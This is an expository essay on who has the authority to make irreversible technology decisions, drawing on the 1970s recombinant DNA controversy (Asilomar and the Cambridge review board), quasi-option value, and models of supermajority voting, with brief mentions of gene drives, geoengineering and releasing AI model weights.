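# Irreversible technology decisions and the authority needed to make them

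## Why irreversible decisions raise a question about authority

A decision is irreversible if undoing its effects is impossible or would take more sacrifice or time than those affected would accept. Several decisions about technology may be irreversible. A laboratory could release an organism engineered to spread its own genes through a wild population. A government could dim sunlight by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. Astronomers could signal to other civilizations, and companies could build AI more capable than people. Each of these decisions would affect people who had no part in making it, and people disagree about who, if anyone, has the authority to make it on their behalf.

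The difficulty shows up in an ordinary vote. The encyclopedia entry *Majority Rule* defines majority rule as counting every member's vote equally and letting no minority override a majority. In its stronger form, a majority vote settles the matter for the whole group, and the minority cannot delay it. In *Majority Rule*, Novak (2014) surveyed the scholarship and concluded that researchers have underexplored why the losers go along with this. The losers may think the procedure is fair, since their votes counted as much as anyone's. They may see that they are outnumbered and that resisting would leave them worse off than giving way. They may also expect to win a later vote and repeal what they dislike.

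An irreversible decision takes away the losing side's hope of undoing it. Suppose the losers have a one in four chance of overturning a law at each election. The law then has about a 24 percent chance (0.75^5) of surviving five elections. But if it licensed the release of something nobody can take back, its effects are certain to outlast all five elections, even if the losers win every one. They have become permanent losers on that issue, and *Complexities of Majority Voting*, an essay on voting theory, notes that a division into permanent winners and losers seems to undermine both the legitimacy and the stability of majority rule.

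This argument has limits, because the outvoted still had an equal vote and may win on other issues. Ordinary political decisions also have effects that nobody can undo, such as deaths in war and valleys flooded by dams, and few would say that every such decision needs special authority. So the argument has to rest on how large and lasting the effects are, and irreversibility comes in degrees. Refusing a technology can also be irreversible, as when a patient dies before a treatment arrives. But foreigners and later generations never had a vote, so the hope of winning the next one never gave them a reason to accept a decision.

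In this debate, legitimacy means the right of a person or body to make a decision for others. Authorization is an act, such as a vote, a law or a grant of consent, by which people give someone that right. A mandate is authorization given in advance for a particular course of action. A newly elected government has authorization to govern, but it has no mandate to reduce the sunlight reaching Earth if nobody raised the matter in the campaign.

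Whether someone has the right to make a decision is separate from whether the decision is correct. A doctor has no right to treat a competent adult against her will, even with the best drug, and a parliament can legitimately pass a foolish law. This difference matters less when decisions are reversible, because a legitimate body can notice and correct its mistakes. An irreversible decision raises two worries, because the losing side cannot revise it and nobody can repair a mistake. People concerned mainly about the losing side will want more people to agree beforehand, while those concerned mainly about mistakes will want better judgment, which a larger vote may not supply.

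### Four positions

Some people argue that irreversible decisions need wider authorization than usual because those who are outvoted can never get the decision reversed. They should therefore have more say beforehand, perhaps through a supermajority, a required share of votes greater than one half. Advocates also have doubts about the people who would otherwise decide. *Dealing With Experts*, published by Science for the People, an organization of politically radical scientists, during the 1970s dispute over genetic engineering, pointed out that scientists stand to gain publications, appointments, esteem and entry into business from rapid discovery. Even entirely honest scientists can therefore face a different balance of personal benefit and risk from most working people.

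The argument for letting experts decide on precautions is that voting cannot determine how dangerous a technology is. Specialists often see a danger years before the public has heard of the technology, and they can adjust precautions as evidence comes in. Peterson (2010), in *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*, describes reform-minded scientists of the period who wanted open public discussion but thought scientists should lead on policy because only they could tell whether the risks outweighed the benefits. The weakness of this argument is that experts disagree. *Promise and Hazards of Recombinant DNA Research* (FAS, 1976), an issue of the Federation of American Scientists' newsletter, divided opinion on the subject into three schools of thought.

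Defenders of ordinary law and elections can reply to both camps that a society already has bodies with the right to decide. Legislatures can hire experts and hold hearings, and voters can remove their members. An extra hurdle for irreversible decisions would let a minority preserve the status quo, which may itself be doing lasting harm. Somebody would also still have to decide, by ordinary means, which decisions count as irreversible.

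Another view is that innovators need no prior permission. Its best argument is that nobody can show in advance what an inquiry will yield, so a gatekeeper will see a project's imagined harms more vividly than the benefits lost by blocking it. Advocates add that society can punish or compensate for actual damage afterwards, and for research they also invoke freedom of inquiry. This view is hardest to defend when harm is irreversible, because compensation may be impossible. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) also describes a statistical problem with letting everyone act on their own judgment. The more people who can each take a harmful step alone, the more likely it is that one of them will misjudge it as beneficial.

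### Scientists pause their own work

All four positions had defenders in the controversy over recombinant DNA, which is made by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium with strains that live in the human gut. Fredrickson (1991) reports in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* that Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, telephoned Berg to object. According to Peterson, Berg called off the experiments in early 1972.

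The fear was that the harm could not be undone, because bacteria multiply and nobody can collect them once they have spread. The molecular biologist Liebe Cavalieri argued in a 1976 article, reproduced on the web page *Dr. Liebe Frank Cavalieri (born 1919)*, that people could at least in theory limit the atomic bomb or nerve gas, but could not control a new form of life once it was released. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff warned in the journal *Science* that year of the terrifying irrevocability of such experiments, according to the Luxembourg magazine forum (2015). There was no evidence of actual harm, and no easy way to get it. The French biologist Philippe Kourilsky, whose recollection Fredrickson quotes, asked how anyone could establish the reality without experimenting, and so without taking some risk.

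In July 1974 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences that Berg chaired published a letter asking scientists everywhere to defer certain experiments until an international meeting could consider the hazards. No law required them to comply, but as far as anyone can know they did, according to *Existential Risk and Science Governance* (Sundaram, 2023).

The meeting took place at the Asilomar Conference Center in California on 24–27 February 1975. *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) reports 155 participants: 83 from American research, governmental and industrial institutions, 51 from comparable institutions abroad, and 21 journalists. The organizers invited people chosen by the session chairmen, people doing or considering the research, and experts on its hazards, but did not seek official representatives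 of governments or scientific bodies. On the last day the participants debated a draft statement section by section, amended it and voted by show of hands.

Participants at the Asilomar conference decided that most recombinant DNA work should resume under containment matched to the estimated risk. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of containment. Minimal-risk work required only the ordinary good practice of a clinical laboratory, while high-risk work required air locks, negative pressure and showers at the exit. The statement also called for biological barriers, namely host bacteria that could not survive in nature and carriers of DNA that could grow only in specified hosts. It deferred some experiments altogether, including cloning DNA from highly pathogenic organisms, cloning toxin genes,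 and growing more than ten litres of culture that could make products harmful to people, animals or plants. Precautions were to be strictest at the start and to change as knowledge improved.

In effect, the scientists tried to make the decision reversible, so that a laboratory could destroy a bad result before it spread. This is a good answer to the worry about mistakes as long as containment holds, but the statement conceded that physical containment and careful procedure could not rule out escape. It does less to answer the worry about authority, because the people who judged how much risk the public should bear were mostly people who wanted to do the experiments.

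The agenda was also narrow. It included a session on ethical and legal concerns, but Sundaram notes that it omitted biological warfare and gene therapy. Sundaram also quotes the historian Charles Weiner's complaint that the participants had treated the issue as a technical problem with a technical fix, and counts only a handful of lawyers and one bioethicist among them. Enforcement also got little attention. The statement urged individual scientists to use its proposals as a guide until national bodies wrote codes of practice. In the United States, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research, released such guidelines on 23 June 1976.

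### The Cambridge review board

That same day the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held the first of two crowded public hearings on Harvard's plan to build a laboratory for the research. Sadowsky, in *Rosovsky Tries to Ease Fears About Recombinant-DNA Lab*, reported that a Harvard dean called the hazards "entirely acceptable". At the second, on 7 July, the council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium. According to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, the moratorium covered experiments needing P3 or P4 containment, the two highest of the four levels in the NIH guidelines. The council also voted to set up an Experimentation Review Board.

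James Sullivan, the city manager, chose the board's members. In his letter to the council, Sullivan (1976) explained that he had rejected a mixture of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens because the two camps would spend their time trying to sway the neutrals. He had also rejected a board of scientists, because the city's problem arose from disagreement among scientists and he doubted that he could find knowledgeable ones without preconceived views. Instead he named nine residents: the city's health commissioner, who chaired the board, a physician certified in infectious diseases, a public health nurse, a nun who was secretary to a hospital's board of directors, a structural engineer, an academic in environmental policy, a businessman and former mayor, a former city councillor, and a member of a neighbourhood citizens' committee. They were "lay" in the sense that they came from outside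 the disputed field, though several knew a good deal about medicine. Later accounts give the board eight members or seven, so its membership may have changed after August.

Sullivan asked the board, which could only advise, to consider whether research at the P3 level might harm public health within the city. He did not ask whether the research was worth doing or what people might eventually use it for. He also left out harm outside the city, although an escaped bacterium could spread there.

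The board's members met twice a week for four months and heard both sides as a jury would, according to Cambridge Day. They recommended letting P3 research proceed under the NIH guidelines, with extra conditions. The most important condition required every P3 experiment to use a host of at least "EK2" grade, a weakened *E. coli* that rarely survives outside the laboratory. Dalton, in *DNA, Eventually*, found that scientists on both sides were impressed. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biochemist who supported the research, thought the conditions strict enough for P4 work. George Wald, a Harvard biologist who opposed it, said the board had "exercised sober judgement". Wald had lost on a matter he thought dangerous, yet he respected how the board had reached its conclusion. One man's remark proves little, but it suggests that a fair hearing can help the losing side accept a decision, as the hope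 of repeal does in ordinary politics.

The council passed the recommendations into law on 7 February 1977 by nine votes to none. City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) required safety manuals and training, a community representative on each institution's biohazards committee, and efforts to monitor whether host organisms survived in laboratory workers. It also created a city committee to review every proposal, banned experiments too hazardous for P3 with EK2, and set a fine of 200 dollars a day. The unanimous vote overstated the council's agreement. Dalton reported in *City Council Approves DNA Research* that Mayor Alfred Vellucci joined the majority only after his own amendment, a total ban, had failed, and that he filed an affidavit recording his opposition. Barbara Ackerman, the councillor who steered the measure through, favoured the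 research and doubted that the city could stop it, since scientists would carry on "in their basements in Belmont", a neighbouring town.

Some Harvard scientists thought the city should not be involved. The Harvard Crimson's *Behind the Genetics Controversy* (1978) describes their shock at what they saw as an infringement of academic freedom. Fredrickson, who directed the NIH from 1975 to 1981, took a related view of Asilomar. He thought that by restricting themselves, the scientists had put at risk the freedom their work depended on.

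Asilomar is a fairly pure case of caution by experts, but Cambridge is harder to classify. Lay residents played an unusual part, but the authority came from an ordinary elected council, which could impose the pause on one city by simple majority and lift it whenever it liked. The city could also revise the law, and in 1981, as industry took up the technique, it replaced project-by-project review with a system of permits, according to Cambridge Day. By the late 1970s biologists had carried out more than 250 studies with recombinant DNA and seen no sign of harm to people or the environment. That is good evidence that those who judged the risk acceptable were correct, but it cannot show that they had the right to impose it on their neighbours.

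Choosing among the four positions depends on how far the effects of a step can be undone, who will bear them (including people not yet born), and whether those people can agree to the step. It also depends on how much agreement is enough and whether an emergency can excuse acting without it. If someone in the next town can go ahead anyway, it also matters what one community's refusal would achieve.

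## Kinds and degrees of irreversibility

In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein observed that many treaties and statutes treat irreversible risks as a special class, and he agreed that such risks justify extra precautions. He also pointed out that people use the word "irreversible" loosely. Every death is irreversible, and so is every decision, because time runs in one direction. Someone who spends Tuesday morning playing tennis will never get that morning back. If the word covers all of these cases, it can't distinguish the risks that need special treatment from the rest.

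Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, later described a loss as irreparable if nothing can restore the earlier state of affairs, or if what people can do is not enough. He added that outsiders may never know whether it is enough, so experts cannot always settle by themselves whether a decision is irreversible. For example, a mining company may replant a hillside and consider it restored, while the people who used to live there consider it gone. Ecologists can count the plants that have returned, but they cannot decide for the villagers whether that makes up for the loss.

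### How effects become hard to undo

Extinction is the clearest case of physical irreversibility. Nobody has yet re-established a wild population of an extinct species. Even so, physical irreversibility is a matter of degree. *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in an OECD manual on cost-benefit analysis, notes that people may one day recreate extinct species, and that a cleared primary forest can grow back as a secondary forest that looks much the same but has different ecological features.

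Organisms that spread after release are a different problem, because the harm grows while people look for a remedy. In 1935 Australian scientists imported about a hundred cane toads from Hawaii to Queensland, bred them and released the young to eat beetles damaging the sugar cane. For a short time, a few people with nets could probably have reversed that decision. Millions of the toads' descendants now live across much of northern Australia.

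Published knowledge also spreads, but it does no harm until someone uses it. Governments cannot make physicists forget how a nuclear weapon works, but they can restrict access to the enriched uranium or plutonium it requires. This is why Cavalieri could think, during the recombinant DNA dispute, that the atomic bomb was easier to limit than a new form of life. Restricting materials works less well for software, because people use the published file itself.

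Lock-in is a state in which an arrangement persists because other people's habits, investments and legal rights have made it very difficult or impossible to change. When Sweden switched from driving on the left to the right in September 1967, no driver could have made the change alone, and the government needed years of preparation to make everyone switch on the same day. Every new road and left-hand bus stop had made the switch more expensive.

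Other effects can be reversed, but only with great effort. In 1942 British government scientists tested anthrax bombs on Gruinard, an uninhabited island off the Scottish coast, and the spores survived in the soil for decades. Contractors drenched the ground with formaldehyde and seawater in 1986, and the government declared the island safe in 1990.

### Four scales

The word "irreversible" covers four separate questions, which the Gruinard tests help distinguish: how much money and effort it takes to undo the effects, how long that takes, how much of the harm remains afterwards, and how many people are affected. The cleanup of Gruinard was laborious and came more than forty years after the tests, but little harm remained and few people had suffered any, because nobody lived there. If an obscure beetle went extinct, no amount of money, effort or time could bring it back, yet its loss might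 make no difference to anyone's life.

The table below places four technologies on these scales. A gene drive is a genetic modification that more than half of an organism's offspring inherit, so it can spread through a wild population. Stratospheric aerosol injection dims sunlight with sprayed particles. An AI model's weights are the numbers set during training, and anyone who has a copy can run the model without its developer's permission. The entries are rough judgments that assume each step goes ahead at full scale.

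| Step | Cost of undoing | Time to undo | Harm that would remain | People reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing a gene drive that can spread without limit | Unknown; would need a second engineered release to counter the first | Years at least, over many generations of the organism | Ecological damage done in the meantime, and probably some engineered DNA | Everyone who depends on the species or its ecosystem, often in several countries |
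| Injecting aerosols into the stratosphere | Low for stopping the flights; possibly very high once the particles offset a lot of warming | One to two years for most particles to fall out | Deaths and losses from altered weather while the programme ran | Everyone on Earth |
| Sending a signal to another star | No expenditure can recall it | Never | All of it, if a hostile civilization receives the signal; none if nobody does | Nobody, or everyone, including later generations |
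| Publishing an AI model's weights | Trivial for deleting the original; prohibitive for finding every copy | Never, though the model may become obsolete | Whatever users can still do with the model that defences fail to stop | Anyone whom a user could harm, in any country |

Aerosol injection is the most reversible of the four in terms of time, but it is certain to affect everyone. It could also become less reversible with use. If governments stopped abruptly after decades of spraying, the warming that the particles had offset would return within years, a danger known as termination shock. An irreversible act, however, does not always cause irreversible harm. Nobody can take back a transmitted signal or released model weights, but nobody may ever receive the signal, and most of the model's users may do nothing harmful with it.

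Which scale of irreversibility matters most depends on the worry about authority. For people who fear mistakes, it is the cost and time of undoing a decision, because these determine how good the judgment must be beforehand. People who worry about imposing decisions on others will care most about how many people a decision affects and what harm would remain for them.

### The value of waiting to learn

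*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) showed that being able to learn from waiting is an additional reason to delay an irreversible step. The French economist Claude Henry showed the same in separate work that year. Arrow and Fisher called this benefit quasi-option value, meaning the value of what can be learned by waiting, which is available only if the irreversible step has not yet been taken.

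The OECD gives the example of a forest that a government could clear for farming. The government knows roughly what the crops would be worth but not what the forest is worth, because the plants in it may hold valuable genetic information or nothing of interest. The government could keep the forest for now, find out what is in it, and then decide. An analyst using the ordinary method would overlook this option, because they would compare only the expected benefits of clearing the forest now with those of preserving it for good, and choose the larger.

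Some simple numbers make the point clearer. Suppose that an irreversible step yields 20 if someone takes it today, and later turns out to be worth a further 100 or to cost 120, with equal chances. Someone who waits loses the 20. Leaving out discounting, so that later gains count as much as present ones, the expected values are:

- Act now: 20 + ½(100) − ½(120) = 10.
- Wait and learn the outcome: ½(100) + ½(0) = 50, since the decision-maker acts only on good news.
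- Wait without learning anything: 0, since acting blindly later would yield ½(100) − ½(120) = −10, and refusing is better.

Waiting is much better than acting now if it brings knowledge (50 against 10) but worse if it brings none (0 against 10), even though the step is equally irreversible in both cases. Irreversibility is therefore a reason to delay only when waiting brings knowledge.

Waiting for evidence is worthwhile only if the evidence is fairly reliable. Suppose a study gives the correct answer with probability *q*, whichever the answer is. Waiting for the study and acting only on a good result has an expected value of ½[100*q* − 120(1 − *q*)], or 110*q* − 60. That exceeds 10 only if *q* is above about 0.64. A study that is right 60 percent of the time would not be worth waiting for, even though it is better than a coin toss.

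OECD discusses two ways to measure quasi-option value. The first compares waiting and learning with never taking the step, and gives a value of 50 in this example. The second compares it with the best choice open to someone who must commit today, which is to act for an expected 10, and gives a value of 40. OECD considers the second measure more precise. The 40 is also the most a decision-maker should pay for the chance to wait and learn, on top of losing the initial 20.

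Sunstein follows this reasoning in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, arguing that when regulators do not know how large or likely an irreversible harm is, they should buy an "option" to prevent it later. In his 2018 paper, he describes this as paying a premium to freeze the status quo and stay flexible while new information comes in. He treats it as a form of the precautionary principle, the rule that a threat of serious or irreversible harm justifies protective action before the science is certain. But the premium can be too high, and anyone asked to pay 60 for the option in the example should refuse.

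The cost of undoing a step also affects the result. Suppose that someone who acts now and then gets bad news can pay an amount *c* to reverse the step in time to avoid the loss of 120. Acting now is then worth 20 + 50 − ½*c*, which is better than waiting only if *c* is less than 40. If *c* is 120 or more, reversal is not worth paying for, and acting now is worth 10 again. Waiting can therefore be the better choice even when a step can be undone.

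Quasi-option value also counts against permanent bans. In the example, a ban that nobody can lift is worth 0, while a pause for study is worth 50. The OECD similarly argues that as long as some possible finding would justify clearing the forest, keeping the choice open is better than committing to preserve it forever. People who oppose a technology on these grounds should therefore want a moratorium that ends when the evidence arrives.

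Economists have made few estimates of how much quasi-option value matters. OECD describes a 2002 study of tropical forest in Costa Rica by Bulte and colleagues, which found that uncertainty about the forest's value justified conserving more of it. But this uncertainty mattered considerably less than more ordinary questions, such as how to count the forest's benefits to the rest of the world. By contrast, Corrigan and colleagues (2008) found a large effect when they surveyed 158 people about improving the water in Clear Lake, Iowa. The implied cost of giving up the chance to learn for another year was more than three quarters of what respondents would pay, on average, for the improvement. The sample was small and the questions were hypothetical, so the survey is weak evidence of how much people would actually pay to wait.

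All of these calculations add up gains and losses as if they went to one person. Suppose instead that a company receives the 20 and the possible 100, while strangers bear the possible loss of 120. For the company, acting now is worth 20 + ½(100) = 70, and waiting to learn whether the step will hurt the strangers is worth at most 50. The company will act now, although waiting would be much better for everyone taken together. Quasi-option value may justify delaying a decision, but whether it is delayed depends on who has the authority to make it and whose losses they count.

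### Learning that requires acting

Fisher and Hanemann (1985) explained in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher's result concerns cases in which knowledge comes with time, whatever the decision-maker does. For example, botanists can survey a forest while it stands. But for some technologies, the only way to discover the effects is to use the technology, which was Kourilsky's difficulty with recombinant DNA.

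In *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène*, Charlier found that the argument for delay can disappear when only an irreversible commitment produces new information. Charlier's example is the release of genetically modified organisms. In such a case, waiting would teach nothing, so with the numbers above its value would be 0 and acting now would be better.

A small trial may avoid this dilemma. Suppose someone can take a tenth of the step, with a tenth of the gains and losses, and learn the outcome before deciding on the rest. The trial yields 2 at once. If the news is good, the trial and the later expansion together yield 100. If it is bad, the trial loses 12. The expected value is 2 + ½(100) − ½(12) = 46, nearly as much as that of learning without taking any risk.

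Starting with a small trial works only if the trial stays small. A few organisms that carry a gene drive could in principle spread it as far as a large release would. A small trial may also miss effects that appear only when many people use a technology. The social theorist David Collingridge described a related dilemma, in which people can't easily foresee a technology's effects while it is still easy to change, and by the time they understand those effects, the technology has become entrenched.

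### When learning does not favour keeping options open

*Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (Epstein, 1980) shows mathematically that expecting to learn more is not always a reason to keep more options open, although it is in the forest example. In Epstein's model, a person makes a choice, receives some evidence, makes another choice, and only then learns the truth. One body of evidence is more informative than another if anyone, whatever their aims, would do at least as well with it as with the other.

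The rule does hold when the irreversible step is all-or-nothing. Anyone who would wait for weak evidence would also wait for strong evidence, because better evidence can raise the value of waiting but cannot change the value of a commitment already made.

Epstein then considered a planner who can convert any share of some farmland to highways but can never convert it back. Here too, the more the planner expects to learn, the less land he should pave at first. For example, suppose an acre kept as farmland will be worth either 10 more or 10 less than an acre of road, with equal chances. If the planner will learn nothing, keeping the acre has no expected advantage. If he will learn which is true, he can keep the acre if farmland is worth more and pave it if road is worth more, so the expected advantage of keeping it at first is ½(10) + ½(0) = 5.

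The rule fails for saving. Spending money is irreversible because it reduces what a person can invest later. Someone who expects to learn how well an investment will pay has a reason to save more now, so that she has money to invest if the news is good. But the knowledge will also make her better off later, which is a reason to save less and spend more now. Epstein showed that the outcome depends on her relative risk aversion, a measure of how quickly additional money loses its value to her as she gets richer. The prospect of learning makes her save more if her relative risk aversion is below 1 and less if it is above 1, and has no effect if it is exactly 1.

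The reversal can be slight. In one case of Epstein's model, without discounting, a person with a relative risk aversion of 2 earns no interest at first and can later make an investment that is equally likely to quadruple or shrink to a quarter of its value. She initially saves about 71 percent of her wealth if she expects to learn nothing about the outcome, and about 70 percent if she expects to learn which it will be.

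Epstein found a similar ambiguity for a firm that must order machinery before it knows what price its product will fetch, but can hire workers after receiving some evidence about the price. If workers can easily do the machines' job, the firm orders fewer machines than it would if no evidence were coming, and relies on hiring later. If workers are useless without machines, it may order more, since only a firm with plenty of machines can expand when the price looks good. An irreversible commitment can therefore increase someone's ability to respond to news.

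The same issue arises with pollution, which seems closer to dangerous technologies than savings do. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) studied a good whose consumption may cause damage later, while scientists gradually learn how severe the damage will be. They found that the prospect of learning more justifies cutting consumption earlier only if people's prudence, which measures how strongly uncertainty about the future makes them save, is more than twice their absolute risk aversion. For a person with constant relative risk aversion, this means that relative risk aversion must be below 1, the same threshold Epstein found. Gollier and colleagues call their conditions quite restrictive but plausible.

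*The irreversibility effect in environmental decisionmaking* (2007) gives more support to the general rule. Its analytical and numerical results suggest that the prospect of learning favours flexibility in more cases than economists had recognized, though the effect fails when people are unwilling to shift consumption between earlier and later periods.

Epstein's doubts apply mainly to decisions about amounts, such as how much to emit or how many particles to spray. Publishing a model's weights or releasing a gene drive that can spread without limit is closer to an all-or-nothing choice. In such choices, the prospect of learning always makes waiting more attractive, but acting now may still be better because the benefits lost by waiting can exceed the value of the knowledge.

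### Refraining can be irreversible too

People who favour a technology can object that refusing it also has irreversible effects, such as the deaths of patients who were waiting for a treatment. In climate policy, the OECD finds that governments may be unable to recover money spent on cutting emissions, but may also be unable to reverse the warming if they wait. Irreversibility therefore cannot settle a decision unless people consider the harms of not acting as well as those of acting.

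This objection is right that a death from delay matters as much as a death from haste, and the calculation has to include both. If delay causes additional harm *L* in the earlier example, the value of waiting falls from 50 to 50 − *L*, and waiting is the better choice only if *L* is less than 40. When a disease kills many people and further study would teach little, waiting will often be the worse choice.

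Delaying a technology and releasing it can both cause permanent losses, but they differ in the choices that remain afterward. Suppose a vaccine would save 1,000 lives a year and regulators study it for two years. During the delay, 2,000 people die whom the vaccine would have saved, but the regulators can still approve or reject it. Now suppose the vaccine is a live virus engineered to spread from person to person. If the regulators release it and it proves dangerous, they can no longer withhold it, and the harm may continue for as long as the virus circulates.

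But this difference sometimes favours acting. Conservationists who decline to capture the last breeding pair of a species may lose the chance to save it. Health officials who wait to see whether an outbreak is serious may find it has become too large to contain. So those who want to delay a step should be able to show that it will still be possible later and that its benefits will still be available.

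The objection also affects the argument that people outvoted on an irreversible decision need more protection because they cannot reverse it at a later election. Losing a vote to prevent an irrecoverable release is final, while supporters of a technology who lose a vote can usually propose it again. But a refusal is also final for patients who will die before the next vote, so they have as strong a claim to be heard before the decision as anyone whom the release might harm.

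## How large a majority an irreversible decision needs

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock (1962), in *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, imagined a person choosing a voting rule before she knows which side of future votes she will be on. The more people who must agree, the less harm she can expect from other people's decisions. That harm reaches zero at unanimity, because she can then refuse anything that hurts her. But the time and effort of reaching agreement rise steeply near unanimity, because every member can then demand most of the gain in return for consenting. She should pick the threshold that minimizes the sum of the expected harm and the time and effort of reaching agreement.

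Being outvoted does more harm when the decision cannot be reversed. A law with a one in four chance of repeal at every election lasts four terms on average, so if it does the losing side 10 units of harm a term, it will do them an average of 40 in all. If nobody can undo the decision and the harm lasts twenty terms, the total is 200.

To see how this could affect the threshold, let *k* be the share of voters who must agree. Suppose the expected harm is the loss multiplied by (1 − *k*), and reaching agreement costs 10*k*/(1 − *k*), which grows without limit as *k* approaches 1. Their sum is lowest when *k* = 1 − √(10/loss), which is 50 percent for the law that voters can repeal and about 78 percent for the irreversible decision. The figures depend on these invented curves, but a larger loss will generally raise the threshold.

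Buchanan and Tullock favoured something close to unanimity where a collective decision could do a person severe damage, as when a zoning board needs the consent of nearly all the neighbours to change the permitted use of a plot. They added that without such protection, a person might prefer to leave the matter to private action. With a dangerous technology, however, private action may be what causes the harm, so a high threshold for approving a release protects people only if the law forbids unapproved releases.

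### When one mistake is worse than the other

In Buchanan and Tullock's model, voters have conflicting interests, but people may also want the same thing and disagree about the facts, such as whether an engineered organism is safe. According to *Counting the Many*, by the political theorist Melissa Schwartzberg, Rousseau and Condorcet saw value in supermajorities when a mistake would be grave, such as convicting an innocent person.

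It is possible to calculate how large the majority should be in such cases. Suppose that each voter independently judges whether an action is good and is right with probability *p*, which is above one half. Before the vote, the chance that the action is good is *q*. A good action brings a gain of *G* and a bad one a loss of *L*. Each yes vote multiplies the odds that the action is good by *p*/(1 − *p*), and each no vote divides them by the same amount. If *d* is the number of yes votes minus the number of no votes, the odds after the vote are:

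[*q*/(1 − *q*)] × [*p*/(1 − *p*)]^*d*

Acting is worthwhile if these odds are greater than *L*/*G*. Taking logarithms gives the margin required:

*d* > ln[(*L*/*G*)(1 − *q*)/*q*] / ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)]

In *Are qualified majority rules special?*, Nitzan and Paroush (1984) derived the best majority threshold from the number of voters, their ability and the initial bias towards the status quo.

Suppose voters are right 60 percent of the time, the action is as likely to be good as bad, and the possible loss is 100 times the possible gain. Votes in favour must then outnumber votes against by more than ln(100)/ln(1.5), or about 11.4. Among 101 voters, 57 in favour and 44 against is enough, since the margin is 13. A committee of 11 could never approve the action, because a unanimous vote would give a margin of 11.

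The required margin is a fixed number of votes, regardless of the size of the electorate. Among 1,001 voters, 507 would be enough, which is less than 51 percent. On these assumptions, a hundredfold difference between loss and gain would require a large supermajority in a small committee but barely more than half the votes in a national referendum.

That conclusion assumes that voters make their mistakes independently, which they rarely do. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that jurors, and the members of many expert panels, base their votes on a shared body of evidence. Suppose all voters rely on one safety study, and such studies are right 90 percent of the time. Even a unanimous vote of millions can only reflect what the study found, so the odds that the action is good cannot rise above 9 to 1. The example requires odds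 above 100 to 1, which no majority can supply. When errors are shared, better evidence helps more than a higher threshold. Three independent studies of the same quality would raise the odds to 729 to 1 if all three were favourable.

The same reasoning also supports unequal votes. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich (2006) show in *First and Second Best Voting Rules in Committees* that when some members judge better than others, the most accurate rule gives the better judges' votes more weight. In the example above, a specialist who is right 90 percent of the time would get more than five times the weight of an ordinary voter (ln 9/ln 1.5 ≈ 5.4). Someone who wants a supermajority to give the public more say therefore can't rely on this argument alone.

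A higher threshold may also change how people vote. *Feddersen and Pesendorfer meet Ellsberg* recounts Feddersen and Pesendorfer's 1998 proof that requiring more votes to convict can increase the chance of convicting an innocent defendant. If a jury must be unanimous to convict, a juror's vote affects the verdict only when all the others vote guilty. A juror with doubts may decide that the others are probably right and vote guilty too.

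The calculation is very different when people vote according to how a decision will affect them personally. Suppose each winner gains *g* and each loser loses *l*. Total gains exceed total losses only if the share of winners is above *l*/(*g* + *l*). When *g* and *l* are equal, the threshold is one half, which fits a 1969 result by Rae, described in *Preventing the Tyranny of the Majority*. If each loser loses 100 times what a winner gains, one loser among 101 voters would cancel out the gains of the other 100, so all 101 would have to be in favour. The economist Martin Weitzman's proposed supermajority for solar geoengineering is also based on unequal losses.

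With the same hundredfold difference in stakes, the threshold is 57 of 101 votes if voters are judging a danger they all share, and all 101 if each voter is reporting their own prospects. Real voters do both, and no one can tell from a ballot which of the two a voter was doing.

### Voting when the group can wait

Being able to wait and learn before an irreversible step can only help a person deciding alone, but the effect on a group is less straightforward. *The option to wait in collective decisions and optimal majority rules* (Messner and Polborn, 2012) models voters who can adopt an irreversible project now or vote on it again later. Each voter knows whether she would gain from the project in the first period, but will learn about the second only if the group waits. If the group had to decide once and for all, a simple majority would be best under the model's symmetrical assumptions.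 When the group can wait, the best threshold is between 7/11 (about 64 percent) and two thirds, and a simple majority becomes the worst choice, even worse than unanimity.

Suppose, for example, that a project costs everyone 77 a year and pays 100 a year to that year's winners, and that everyone has an even chance of being a winner in any year. Over two years, someone who will win this year expects 100 + 50 − 154 = −4 from adopting it now. But if a large electorate decides by simple majority, there is roughly an even chance that it will adopt the project next year anyway. She would then expect to lose 27, so waiting is worth about −13.5 to her. She therefore votes for a project she expects to make her worse off, to collect this year's gain. Under a two-thirds rule, the project would almost certainly fail next year, so she can safely vote against it.

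The same rule makes voters less cautious about cheaper projects. If a project costs 22 a year, someone who will lose this year expects to gain 50 − 44 = 6 from adopting it now. Under simple majority she would do better to wait, because an even chance of adoption next year is worth about 14 to her. Under a two-thirds rule the project is unlikely to pass later, so waiting is worth almost nothing and she votes for it now, which makes a vote that would have been divided unanimous for immediate adoption.

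Messner and Polborn consider this desirable because the projects that benefit are good on average. It would be less desirable if voters had underestimated the danger. A supermajority rule intended to slow new technology can also lead doubters to approve something before the opportunity passes.

Messner and Polborn also found that a group of more than five voters can be worse off with the option to wait than without it, even if it uses the best single threshold. Setting a low threshold for the first vote and a high one for the second would solve this problem. But they doubt this would often be practical, since nobody could determine objectively whether a proposal was new or an old one under another name.

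Their model gives less support to special rules for irreversible decisions than it first appears to. When they allowed voters to repeal a project, the case for a supermajority became stronger, with the best threshold between 7/11 and three quarters, provided that repeal needed the same majority. The result depends most on people being unsure whether they will gain or lose later. If everyone already knows, a simple majority is best again. The model also spreads costs evenly across good and bad projects, and includes nothing like a rare catastrophe.

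### Schwartzberg's objections

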